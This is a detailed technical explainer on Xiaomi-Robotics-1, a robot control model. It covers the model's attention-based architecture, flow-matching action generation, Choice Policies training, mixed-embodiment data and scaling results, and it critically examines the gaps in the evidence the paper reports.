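Qwen3-VL divides each image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. Each piece becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network revises layer by layer. In the main version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, each list has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers.

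The network passes information between tokens through a calculation called attention. In every layer, it computes three shorter lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, then adds their values to the first token, giving most weight to the closest matches. For example, given the instruction "put the shoes in the cabinet", the network can add information from the patches that show a shoe to the token for "shoes".

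The software stores the VLM's keys and values from every layer in what programmers call a KV cache. The DiT has tokens of its own for the robot's state and for the steps of the action chunk. Their queries are compared with the VLM's stored keys as well as the DiT's own. *FineART* (2026) writes out the calculation for another two-armed robot model of this type. In simplified form, each DiT layer computes

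$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_a\,[K_v;\,K_a]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_v;\,V_a]$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $v$ marks those from the VLM, and $a$ marks those from the DiT. The length of a key is $d$, and the softmax function converts the matches into weights that add up to one. A token for one step of the left gripper's path can therefore use information from the patches that show the shoe and from the other steps of the path.

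This arrangement is a Mixture-of-Transformers. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) introduced the design with separate weights for text and images in almost every part of the network, but all tokens take part in the same attention. In Xiaomi-Robotics-1, one set of weights processes images and language, and the other processes the robot's state and actions. Black, Brown and colleagues had already divided a robot model this way in *π0* (2024), and found that it performed better with separate weights for the robot's state and actions than with one shared set.

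The two networks interact only through attention, so they need keys of the same length but can otherwise differ in size. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo and colleagues give the DiT as many layers as the VLM but make it narrower so that it runs faster. Each hidden size in the table is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token.

| Version | Layers in each network | Hidden size, VLM / DiT | VLM parameters | DiT parameters | Total | DiT's share |
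|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28 | 2,048 / 1,024 | 2.1 billion | 0.47 billion | 2.6 billion | 18% |
| 5B (main version) | 36 | 2,560 / 1,024 | 4.4 billion | 0.60 billion | 5.1 billion | 12% |
| 10B | 36 | 4,096 / 2,048 | 8.8 billion | 1.5 billion | 10.5 billion | 14% |

The parts of the largest version add up to 10.3 billion parameters, and rounding can't explain the whole difference from 10.5 billion. The two networks grow unevenly from one version to the next. Between the 2B and 5B versions, the VLM doubles in size while the DiT gains only eight layers. Between 5B and 10B, the VLM doubles again and the DiT becomes two and a half times as large. So when a larger version does better in Xiaomi's robot tests, the improvement could come from either network.

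The VLM takes no input from the DiT, so its keys and values stay the same while the DiT works on a chunk. The VLM therefore runs once per chunk, while the DiT runs five times. Timings that Black and colleagues published for π0 show how much time this saves. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, encoding three camera images took 14 milliseconds, the rest of the VLM's work took 32, and ten runs of the smaller action network took 27, for a total of 73. Repeating the VLM's 32 milliseconds of work for each of the ten runs would have raised the total to about 360.

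### From noise to a movement

A chunk for two arms would contain 420 numbers if it had 30 steps, as in the real-robot tests of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and each step used seven numbers per arm for position, rotation and gripper opening. The DiT starts with random values for all of them and gradually adjusts them together until they form a usable movement. It learns to do this through flow matching.

For each training example, the software takes a recorded chunk $a$ and draws an equally long list of random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution centred on zero. It then mixes the two:

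$$\tilde a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\tau$ is the share of the recorded movement in the mixture. At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. As $\tau$ rises, the mixture changes at the constant rate $a - \varepsilon$, which is called the velocity. The DiT receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$, the robot's state $s_t$ and the VLM's stored results for the images $o_t$ and the language $l$. Training adjusts the model so that its output $v_\theta$ comes close to the velocity:

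$$L_{\text{Flow}} = \left\| v_\theta(o_t, l, s_t, \tilde a^{\tau}, \tau) - (a - \varepsilon) \right\|_2^2$$

(The π0 paper prints the velocity with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its own rule for taking steps.)

On the robot there is no recorded movement to mix in. The software starts from noise at $\tau = 0$, asks the DiT for the velocity, and moves the numbers a fifth of the way:

$$a^{\tau+0.2} = a^{\tau} + 0.2\,v_\theta(o_t, l, s_t, a^{\tau}, \tau)$$

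It does this five times, until $\tau$ reaches 1. Mathematicians call this Euler integration.

For example, if a chunk is a single number whose correct value is 1, and the noise happens to be −0.5, the velocity is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Each step adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the number goes from −0.5 to −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and finally 1.

A single step of 1.5 would have reached the same value. The intermediate steps matter when more than one movement is correct. Suppose a boot stands between the gripper and the shoe. In half of the recordings of this situation, the person goes around the boot on the left (−1), and in the other half on the right (+1). A network trained with squared error to output the movement directly would learn to output the average, 0, which would push the gripper into the boot.

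The DiT's first step is also toward the average, because pure noise contains no information about the route. After that, a mixture above zero is more likely to have come from a recording in which the gripper went right, so the best estimate of the velocity shifts in that direction. If a perfectly trained network starts at 0.5, its five steps give 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and 1.00. If it starts at −0.5, it ends at −1. The random starting value determines which way the gripper goes, and both ways are safe. With one large step instead of five, the result would be 0 from any starting point.

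Using more steps follows the curve more accurately but takes longer. Xiaomi uses five equal steps for every chunk. AsyncVLA, a system in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), instead adapts its schedule to the situation and refines the low-confidence parts of a chunk before the robot moves.

Training doesn't use all values of $\tau$ equally often. Guo and colleagues draw them from a Beta distribution that favours noisy mixtures:

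$$u \sim \text{Beta}(1.5,\,1), \qquad \tau = 0.999\,(1-u)$$

About 28% of the draws fall below 0.2, the noisiest fifth of the range, and only 9% fall above 0.8. The formula comes from π0, and Black and colleagues explain it by comparing robot control with image generation. A short text prompt fits so many pictures that their average is easy to predict and not very informative. Camera images of a gripper above a shoe narrow down the possible movements much further, so predicting even the average movement from almost pure noise is hard and warrants more training. When little noise remains, little is left to predict. This is a reasoned guess about where training is most useful, and Guo and colleagues adopt it without testing other distributions.

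The DiT also needs information about how noisy its input is, because the correct velocity for the same input values is different at $\tau = 0.2$ than at $\tau = 0.8$. Adaptive normalisation layers provide this information by scaling and shifting the DiT's internal values by amounts that depend on $\tau$.

### Training the VLM to predict movements

Qwen3-VL has already learned to describe images and answer questions about them before Xiaomi trains it. But a caption such as "a pair of shoes by the door" can be correct without specifying how far the shoes are from the gripper or which way they point. Guo and colleagues therefore train the VLM to predict action chunks as well. They say this makes its internal representations more useful to the DiT and speeds up training.

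The method, called Choice Policies, comes from a humanoid robot project at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted a network that could represent several correct movements without repeated denoising steps, which they considered too slow for controlling a whole humanoid. Their network outputs several candidate chunks at once, with a score for each.

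Xiaomi adds extra tokens after the images and the instruction in the VLM's input. One contains the robot's state. From the outputs of the others, the model produces $K$ candidate chunks $\hat a^1, \dots, \hat a^K$ and $K$ scores $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_K$. Each score is a prediction of how far the candidate lies from the recorded movement, so a low score is good. The loss is

$$L_{\text{Regression}} = \left\|\hat a^{*} - a\right\|_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat s_k - s_k\right)^2, \qquad s_k = \left\|\hat a^{k} - a\right\|_1$$

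The distance $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences, and $\hat a^{*}$ is the candidate closest to the recorded movement. The first term uses only this candidate, while the second uses all the scores.

Suppose $K = 3$ and the chunk is again a single number. The person in the recording went to the right of the boot, so the correct value is 1.

| Candidate | Predicted movement | Actual distance from 1 | Predicted distance (score) | Squared error of the score |
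|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Candidate 1 is closest, so the first term is 0.10. The score errors add another 0.10, for a total loss of 0.20. The first term pulls candidate 1 towards 1 but does not move candidate 2 off the left-hand route. If the next recording shows someone going left, candidate 2 will be closest and will be corrected instead. With only one candidate, training would pull the same prediction back and forth between the two routes.

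Qi and colleagues tested the idea on a humanoid that had to pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher. They used five candidates and measured distance by squared error, whereas Xiaomi uses absolute differences. The robot inserted the plate in 7 of 10 trials when it carried out the candidate with the best score, in 3 of 10 with a randomly chosen candidate, and in none with the average of all five. The average's failure is good evidence that blending these movements doesn't work. The candidates also came to specialise, with one chosen mainly for reaching and the handover, and another for grasping.

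The evidence that Choice Policies is better than other methods is weaker. A diffusion model and a simpler network that predicted a single chunk both inserted the plate in 5 of 10 trials, two fewer than Choice Policies.

Xiaomi uses the method only to train the VLM. The robot carries out the DiT's chunk, not the VLM's candidates. The Berkeley results are therefore weak evidence of how much the method helps here, and Guo and colleagues publish no comparison with a version trained without it.

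Results from Physical Intelligence give some indirect support for training a VLM directly on actions. Black and colleagues compared the original π0, trained only by flow matching, with a version that also learned to predict movements as a series of word-like tokens. The second version followed instructions much more reliably, and almost as well as π0.5. The benefit may well carry over to Xiaomi's method, although that method trains the VLM to predict numbers instead of tokens.

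### Why the DiT cannot use the VLM's candidates

Guo and colleagues found that performance fell when the DiT could attend to the VLM's action tokens, which contain a prediction of the same chunk that the DiT has to produce. They suspect that the DiT had learned to copy this prediction instead of computing the movement from the images and the instruction.

They solve this by excluding these tokens from the DiT's attention, so $K_v$ and $V_v$ in the attention formula cover only the images and the instruction. Training on the candidates still affects the DiT, because it changes the VLM's weights and therefore the keys and values of the image and instruction tokens.

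If a candidate movement is already close to the recorded one, the DiT can reach a low loss by copying it, without learning much about how the position of a shoe should affect the gripper's path. If it learned to copy, then in an unfamiliar hallway where the candidates are poor, it would repeat their errors.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Guo and colleagues don't report how far performance fell or on which tasks. They could have checked for copying by replacing the candidates with wrong ones and measuring whether the DiT's chunk changed to match them. Another possible cause is that the candidates keep changing as the VLM learns, which would give the DiT an unstable input while it is also learning.

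Xiaomi had encountered a similar problem in the earlier *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. Cai and colleagues gave the DiT up to six actions from the chunk the robot was still carrying out as a starting point, so that the next chunk would follow smoothly. Successive actions tend to be alike, so the DiT could continue the earlier movement and make too little use of new images. The robot might then keep reaching for the place where a shoe had been after someone moved it.

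Cai and colleagues therefore allowed only the first few new actions to attend to the old ones, so later actions had to depend on the images, the instruction and the robot's state. They also shifted the position numbers of the new actions by ten so that the network could distinguish them from the old ones.

π0.5 has a comparable barrier, for a more clear-cut reason. In its training, the word-like action tokens are an encoding of the recorded movement itself. An action network that could attend to them would have the correct answer in its input during training and would be helpless on a robot, where no recording exists. Black and colleagues block this path "to avoid information leakage". Xiaomi's action tokens contain the VLM's own prediction, which would still be available on the robot, so it was less obvious in advance that the DiT should do without them.

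### Comparison with Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5

All three models connect a vision-language model (VLM) to a smaller action network through attention and use flow matching to generate movements. They differ in the size of the action network and in how the two parts learn.

| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (5B) | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | Qwen3-VL, about 4.4 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 4.4 billion | PaliGemma, about 3 billion |
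| Action network | 16 layers, about 0.3 billion | 36 layers, 0.6 billion | 18 layers, 0.3 billion |
| Flow-matching steps | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| How the VLM learns to predict movements | Choice Policies | Choice Policies | Word-like action tokens |
| When the action network starts to learn | After the VLM, which is then frozen | Together with the VLM | In the second training stage |

To save time, Cai and colleagues had the DiT in Xiaomi-Robotics-0 use only the last 16 layers of the VLM. The DiT in Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has 36 layers, one for each layer of the VLM, so it can also use results from early in the VLM's processing, which may preserve more detail about shapes and positions. The new model probably takes longer to produce each chunk than the older model's 80 milliseconds, because its DiT has more than twice as many layers and runs the same number of steps, but Guo and colleagues give no figure.

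π0.5 uses a method called FAST to compress each chunk into a short series of tokens, which the VLM learns to predict one after another, like the words of a sentence. Black and colleagues chose these tokens because a model learns from them much faster than from flow matching alone. Producing them one at a time is slow, however, so on the robot a separate action network generates the chunk by flow matching. Choice Policies avoids the one-at-a-time step, since all the candidates come out of a single run of the VLM.

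Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also handles the robot's state differently from π0.5, which converts it to text tokens and passes it through the VLM. In Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the DiT receives the state directly. The VLM also receives a copy, but that copy is part of the action tokens that the DiT can't use.

Xiaomi trains both networks together, which carries a risk. Training calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, and these corrections, called gradients, can pass from the DiT back through the keys and values into the VLM. A new DiT starts with random weights, so its early gradients may be of little use. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that they can interfere with the VLM's training and proposes blocking them. The VLM then has to learn about movement another way, for example by predicting actions itself.

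The technique is now well established. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) describes it as a refinement that applies across several families of robot model, and *FineART* also uses it. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 achieved the same protection by freezing the VLM while the DiT was trained from scratch.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 could block the DiT's gradients from reaching the VLM, because Choice Policies trains the VLM on actions directly. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they do this. If they let the gradients through, preserving what the VLM learned from the web, such as its knowledge of shoes and cabinets, depends more heavily on the ordinary image-and-text examples that Xiaomi mixes into the training data.

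## Training in two stages

Pre-training and post-training use the same objective, so what changes between them is the data and the language that goes with it.

### What pre-training measures

In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo and colleagues add up three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{Flow}} + L_{\text{Regression}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{NTP}}$$

The flow loss is the error in the DiT's velocity, and the regression loss is the error in the VLM's own candidate movements and their scores. The third term is the next-token loss, which developers also use to train ordinary language models. The VLM receives an image and the beginning of a text, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the usual form of the loss is

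$$L_{\text{NTP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_n \mid \text{image},\, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Suppose the text is "a pair of shoes by the door". If the VLM gives "shoes" a probability of 0.8 after "a pair of", that token adds 0.22 to the sum. If the probability is only 0.1, the token adds 2.30.

The flow loss keeps the robot's movements accurate. The regression loss keeps information about distances and directions in the VLM's internal results, where the DiT can use it. The next-token loss protects what the VLM learned before Xiaomi's training, such as what a shoe cabinet looks like. Without this loss, training could overwrite that knowledge (called catastrophic forgetting) wherever doing so slightly improved the predicted movements.

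Xiaomi had already measured the problem on its previous model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. Cai and colleagues trained one version with images and text and another without. The version trained without them scored zero on all ten tests of image understanding. Several of those tests are multiple choice, where random guessing would score well above zero, so this version had probably stopped producing usable answers, though it may have kept some knowledge of objects.

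The version trained with images and text kept most of the original Qwen3-VL's ability. It scored 84.4 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, compared with 88.7 for the original. Its score on questions about charts fell further, from 76.8 to 59.2, but this should matter little for tasks such as tidying a sofa. On ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, it scored 40.8, compared with 40.0 for the original. Cai and colleagues suggest that image-and-text examples made from robot recordings caused this gain, but ERQA has 400 questions, so the gain is about three more correct answers.

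These tests all measure question answering. Neither Xiaomi paper compares robot performance with and without the image-and-text data, and Guo and colleagues don't repeat the tests on the new model.

### The mixture and how Xiaomi saves computation

Guo and colleagues reuse the previous model's collection of more than 80 million image-and-text examples. Some train the VLM to locate an object in a picture, answer a question or write a caption. Others, made partly from robot recordings, train it to plan a task or predict the path of a point.

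During pre-training, the software draws one image-and-text example for every nine from the handheld recordings. The image-and-text share is 10%, down from about 14% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which used a ratio of 1:6. The next-token loss comes from the image-and-text examples and has a weight of 0.1, but its influence also depends on the size of the other losses. For example, if the flow loss were 0.2, the regression loss 0.5 and the next-token loss 1.5, the total would be 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.85, and the weighted next-token loss would make up 18% of it. Guo and colleagues don't publish the actual loss values or compare other weights.

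Examples differ in length, which can waste computation. If three examples have 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, software that arranges them in a regular grid has to pad the shorter ones to 1,000, so 900 of the 3,000 positions are wasted. Guo and colleagues instead pack all the image and text tokens of a batch into one long sequence, which would have 2,100 tokens here, and run the VLM on it once. The attention calculation has to keep the examples apart so that tokens from one don't take information from another. The software then separates the VLM's stored keys and values by example before the DiT uses them.

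They also get more training out of each run of the VLM by reusing its keys and values, which don't depend on $\tau$, the share of the recorded movement in the noisy mixture. For each example, the software draws four values of $\tau$, for instance 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8, and the DiT processes all four mixtures in a single packed run.

If running the DiT on one mixture took a tenth as much compute as running the VLM, the four mixtures would take as much compute as 1.4 VLM runs with the reuse and 4.4 without it. The extra mixtures are less useful than new examples, because they train the DiT at four noise levels on one arrangement of gripper and shoes, while four separate moments would provide four arrangements.

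### From grippers to robots and from descriptions to commands

Xiaomi's project page divides post-training into "embodiment alignment", which adapts the predictions to real robots, and "instruction alignment", which replaces descriptions of a change with the commands people give.

For this stage, Guo and colleagues put together about 10,000 hours of trajectories and set a sampling ratio of 0.5 : 0.5 : 0.5 : 8.5, or 5%, 5%, 5% and 85%.

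| Data | Hours | Number in the ratio | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own mobile and two-armed robots | More than 7,200 | 8.5 | 85% |
| Handheld recordings with instructions | More than 1,000 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Public robot datasets (Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID) | Up to about 1,800 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Images with text | Not applicable | 0.5 | 5% |

The hours for the public datasets are the 10,000 total minus the hours in the other two collections. At these rates, the software draws an hour of Xiaomi's robot data about 2.4 times as often as an hour of handheld data, and more than four times as often as an hour from the public datasets.

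Of the examples that show a robot, 94% come from Xiaomi's own machines. For its simulated tests, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* used Bridge V2 as training data for a WidowX arm and RT-1 for a Google robot. These two robots and those in DROID together account for one example in twenty in post-training. The model should therefore work best on Xiaomi's mobile and two-armed robots. A laboratory with another arm will probably need to fine-tune the model, so "out-of-the-box" is best read as applying to robots like Xiaomi's own.

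According to the project page, the 7,200 hours come from real homes and include tasks such as tidying a sofa, sorting a shoe cabinet and putting away kitchenware. These are similar to the tasks in Xiaomi's out-of-the-box tests. Guo and colleagues don't give the number of homes or say how the hours divide between mobile robots and two-armed robots on fixed stands.

For the out-of-the-box tests, Xiaomi's researchers post-trained the models on a varied selection of the in-house recordings instead of the whole set. They did this to avoid overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything else. They don't give the size of the selection, so the models in those tests may have learned from far fewer than 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's robot data.

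People cut the in-house recordings into meaningful steps, and Qwen3.5 wrote an instruction for each step. This avoids the arbitrary cuts used in pre-training while sparing people much of the writing. For the handheld recordings in this stage, people both chose the cuts and wrote the instructions. Guo and colleagues say that the resulting instructions closely match how people prompt robots. The published examples are somewhat more detailed than ordinary prompts, since three of the five specify which hand to use, and few people would mention the right hand when telling a robot to wipe a shoe.

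The labelled handheld recordings could help the model with the change of language, because they have the same kind of gripper and camera view as the pre-training data and only the wording is new, whereas in the robot recordings the body is new too. But Guo and colleagues don't report a version trained without the handheld share, which at 5% may be too small to matter.

They also remove stretches in which nothing moves. An operator may pause for two seconds to think before reaching for a cup, and a model trained on that pause would learn to predict no movement from that view. A robot running the model could then get stuck, because its camera images barely change while it stands still, and the model may keep predicting a pause.

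Images with text stay in the post-training mixture, at half their earlier share. By contrast, Cai and colleagues post-trained the previous model only on trajectories from a single robot. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has to work with many objects and instructions after this stage, so forgetting earlier training would harm its performance more.

### One output for different bodies

Xiaomi trains one model on data from handheld grippers, which have no joints; two-armed robots on stands, which have no wheels; and mobile robots, which have both arms and a base. It does this by representing the same movement with the same numbers across devices where possible.

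For an arm, write $T_t$ for the current pose of the end-effector relative to the robot's base, and $\hat T_{t+i}$ for its target pose $i$ steps later. The action is

$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat T_{t+i}$$

This is the relative pose that Chi and colleagues used for UMI, with a target in place of a measured position. On a robot, the target and the measured position can differ. For instance, an operator pressing down a lid may send the gripper a target slightly below the lid, which the gripper never reaches. A handheld recording contains only the positions the gripper reached, so it lacks some of the targets a robot needs in order to push.

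For a pose with rotation matrix $R$ and position $p$, the formula gives a position change of $R_t^{\top}(\hat p_{t+i} - p_t)$ and a rotation change of $R_t^{\top}\hat R_{t+i}$. For example, the end-effector might move 5 cm straight forward, with its first axis pointing forward along the fingers.

A person holds the handheld gripper at (2.00, 1.00, 0.80) metres on the map of a kitchen, with the fingers pointing along the map's second axis. The gripper moves forward to (2.00, 1.05, 0.80). The difference in map coordinates is (0, 0.05, 0), and the rotation matrix converts it to the gripper's own axes:

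$$R_t^{\top}(\hat p_{t+i}-p_t) = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0\\0.05\\0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.05\\0\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

A robot's gripper, with its fingers pointing along the first axis of the robot's base, moves forward from (0.40, −0.20, 0.30) to (0.45, −0.20, 0.30) relative to the base. Here $R_t$ is the identity matrix, so the result is again (0.05, 0, 0). Neither gripper turns, so the rotation part is also the same, and the DiT gets identical training values from a person in a kitchen and a robot at a table.

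This only works if "forward" is the same axis on both devices. If the robot's third axis pointed along its fingers instead, the same movement would be (0, 0, 0.05), which means sideways or upwards in the handheld data. Guo and colleagues therefore orient the end-effector axes the same way in all their robot and handheld data, in both stages.

The paper mentions only the orientation of the axes, but the reference point for measuring position also matters when a gripper turns. Suppose a gripper pivots 30 degrees around its fingertips. The fingertips stay in place, while a point 10 cm behind them moves just over 5 cm. If one device tracked the fingertips and another tracked the point behind them, they would record different movements for the same turn. Xiaomi may well correct for this too, though the paper doesn't mention it.

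Mobile robots need more outputs. For the base, the model predicts a velocity, and for the waist a change in position relative to the current one. A full action vector has room for all of these components, and each recording fills in the ones it has. During training, the software masks out the rest, so they don't count towards the loss. For the flow loss, this amounts to

$$L_{\text{Flow}} = \sum_j m_j\,(v_j - u_j)^2$$

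where $v_j$ is the DiT's prediction for component $j$, $u_j$ is the correct value, and $m_j$ is 1 if the recording has that component and 0 if it doesn't.

Filling the gaps with zeros would be simpler but harmful. Whenever a person walked while holding something, a base velocity of zero would train the model to keep the base still in a situation where a robot has to drive.

Since only robot recordings train the base and waist outputs, driving may be a weaker skill than handling objects.

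Driving also changes what the arm actions measure. The handheld device's pose comes from a map of the room, so someone walking at one metre per second produces a one-metre gripper movement in a one-second chunk. A robot measures its gripper's position from its own base, so if it drives a metre with its arm held still, the arm action is zero and the base velocity accounts for the whole movement. The model can't learn from the handheld recordings how to divide movement through a room between wheels and arms, so it has to learn this during post-training.

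### The comparison with language models

Guo and colleagues say that their two-stage method draws on how developers train large language models. The methods share one feature, which is that a large first collection provides variety and a smaller second one brings the model closer to its actual use. A language model first learns to continue all sorts of text, then learns from selected examples to answer requests, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 first learns to continue all sorts of hand movements, then learns to carry out commands.

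But a language model's input and output are text in both stages, while Xiaomi's model has to adapt to different bodies in the second. This may be why Xiaomi needs as much as one hour of post-training data for every ten hours of pre-training data.

"Pre-training" also means something different here. Developers usually start pre-training a language model from random weights, but Xiaomi starts from Qwen3-VL, so most of the network has already been trained extensively before it gets its first gripper recording. Xiaomi first had to have a VLM describe every clip, while web text needs no captions.

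The largest difference from language-model training is at the end, where language-model developers commonly add reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Xiaomi lists a base version of its language model *MiMo*, a version trained on example answers (SFT) and versions trained with reinforcement learning (RL). *MiniCPM5-1B*, a small language model from another developer, also went through reinforcement learning after training on examples.

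Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has no reinforcement learning step. Its post-training uses the same three losses as pre-training, so the model imitates recordings throughout. If it drops a shoe during a trial, nothing in the training that Guo and colleagues describe makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. It can learn to recover from a mistake only if a recording shows a person making and correcting a similar one. Reinforcement learning is harder with robots because someone has to supervise each attempt and put the shoes back, but Guo and colleagues cite a model that does learn from experience, π*0.6 from Physical Intelligence.

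### Missing information about computing power

Guo and colleagues don't say how many graphics processors they used, which type, or for how long. They also leave out the number of training steps and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each parameter update. The only hint is that a "compute budget limit" restricted the scaling experiments to about 20,000 hours of recordings, a fifth of the corpus. Repeating the full run for several versions would evidently have taken too much compute.

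The previous paper gave more detail about training. Cai and colleagues pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 for 40,000 steps of 32,768 examples each, or about 1.3 billion in total. Six-sevenths of these examples came from a robot dataset of about 200 million moments, so the model processed each moment between five and six times on average.

The handheld corpus is far larger. Its 100,000 hours contain 10.8 billion possible starting points at 30 moments per second, the rate Xiaomi used for the earlier model. The old schedule, with nine-tenths of its examples from handheld data, would cover only about 11% of them. That is still more than three examples per second of recording, and neighbouring moments are nearly identical, so such a run could make reasonable use of the corpus. Xiaomi may have trained for much longer than this or somewhat less.

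Without these figures, even a laboratory with comparable recordings can't estimate what it would cost to repeat the pre-training. The figures would also help readers judge the comparisons with π0.5, because either longer training or better data can improve a model's performance.

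## What happens when the data and the model grow

Xiaomi's scaling experiments used only about 20,000 hours of the handheld recordings. Guo and colleagues pre-trained the 5B version of the model separately on roughly 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and the 2B and 10B versions on all 20,000. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports no comparable results for larger amounts of data, including the full 100,000 hours.

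### Errors on recordings kept out of training

Guo and colleagues had each model predict gripper movements for handheld recordings they had kept out of training. They calculated the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded numbers. Squaring makes a 2 cm miss count four times as much as a 1 cm miss.

Training on more recordings lowered the error. The paper shows this as curves and doesn't list the values. On the two smallest datasets, the error fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting, and Guo and colleagues stopped those runs early. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings, the error fell throughout training, and it fell faster with 20,000.

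Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, found nearly the same pattern with a VLA trained on video from head-mounted cameras, for which software estimated the hand movements. The error on held-out video eventually levelled off or rose when the model trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, but kept falling with 10,000 or 20,000 hours.

Overfitting complicates the comparison, because a small dataset looks worse if training runs too long. To account for this, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of the model every 10,000 training steps in *Open-HumanWAM* and judged each dataset by its best copy. Guo and colleagues don't say which copies of the overfitted models they used in their robot tests.

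Model size made less difference to the error. The 10B version had the lowest error and the 2B version the highest, but their curves lie closer together than those for different amounts of data. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model with billions of parameters may already be large enough for this dataset, which would make data the main limit.

A low movement error doesn't guarantee that the robot moves objects correctly. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict how a scene will change. After training on 30,000 hours of video, the best model predicted the position of a pair of hands almost exactly but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong. An error measure based only on gripper positions would miss this kind of mistake, so tests on real robots matter more.

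### The robot test in unfamiliar rooms

Guo and colleagues gave all the pre-trained models the same post-training and tested them on shoe storage, bag packing, table organisation and sofa tidying. The post-training data included all four tasks, but the rooms and particular objects in the tests were new. For comparison, they also post-trained another 5B model directly from the ordinary Qwen3-VL, without pre-training it on the handheld recordings.

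| Version | Hours of handheld pre-training | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5B | 0 | 26% |
| 5B | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5B | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5B | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2B | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10B | 20,000 | 79% |

The model trained on 5,000 hours scored between 53% and 69%. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 added 22. Of those 22 points, 6 came from the last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours.

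Shoe storage improved most. The 5B model never succeeded at this task without handheld pre-training, but succeeded 75% of the time after 20,000 hours of it. The 2B model succeeded 58% of the time and the 10B model 92%. But on sofa tidying, the 10B model did slightly worse than the 5B model (77% against 80%).

Guo and colleagues don't give the number of trials. The three shoe results match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12, so each model may have had 12 attempts at that task. The sofa results, 77% and 80%, can't come from 12 attempts. If both versions had the same number of attempts, each had at least 30. The number of trials therefore probably varied by task, although this is an inference from rounded percentages.

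If each task had 12 trials, each model had 48 in total, and a measured success rate of 75% would be compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 85%. The rise from 26% to 53% would still be convincing. But the 6-point gain from the last doubling of the data would amount to about three trials, and the 4-point difference between the 5B and 10B versions would amount to about two, so either could be luck. The shoe results for the 2B and 10B versions are also weaker evidence than they look, because two equally good models would differ by at least four successes in 12 trials about 15% of the time.

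Other teams took precautions that Guo and colleagues don't mention. Generalist tested GEN-0 with blind comparisons, in which testers don't know which model is controlling the robot. Zheng and colleagues trained each model twice from different random starts, because two runs on the same data can produce models of different ability. Their average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of training data to 0.71 with 20,000, on a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks. That rise makes it more likely that Xiaomi's overall upward trend is real, even if some of the individual steps are not.

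### Whether Xiaomi has found a scaling law

According to 辛's headline, Xiaomi is the first in China to verify a scaling law for robots, which the article explains as steady, predictable improvement from adding data and parameters. Xiaomi also writes on its project page that the robot's success rate rises "steadily and predictably".

Researchers usually mean something more specific, a curve fitted to small training runs that predicts the results of larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error of a language model follows a power law:

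$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training text, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage, which is about 6% for the fitted $\alpha$ of about 0.095.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted curves to more than 400 training runs. They predicted that a language model a quarter the size of Google DeepMind's Gopher, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better with the same amount of computation. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

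Guo and colleagues cite both papers but fit no curve of their own and make no forecast, so their results show a trend and not a scaling law in this sense. Xiaomi eventually pre-trained a model on 100,000 hours, so they could have tested predictability by forecasting that model's error from the four smaller runs and comparing the forecast with the actual error.

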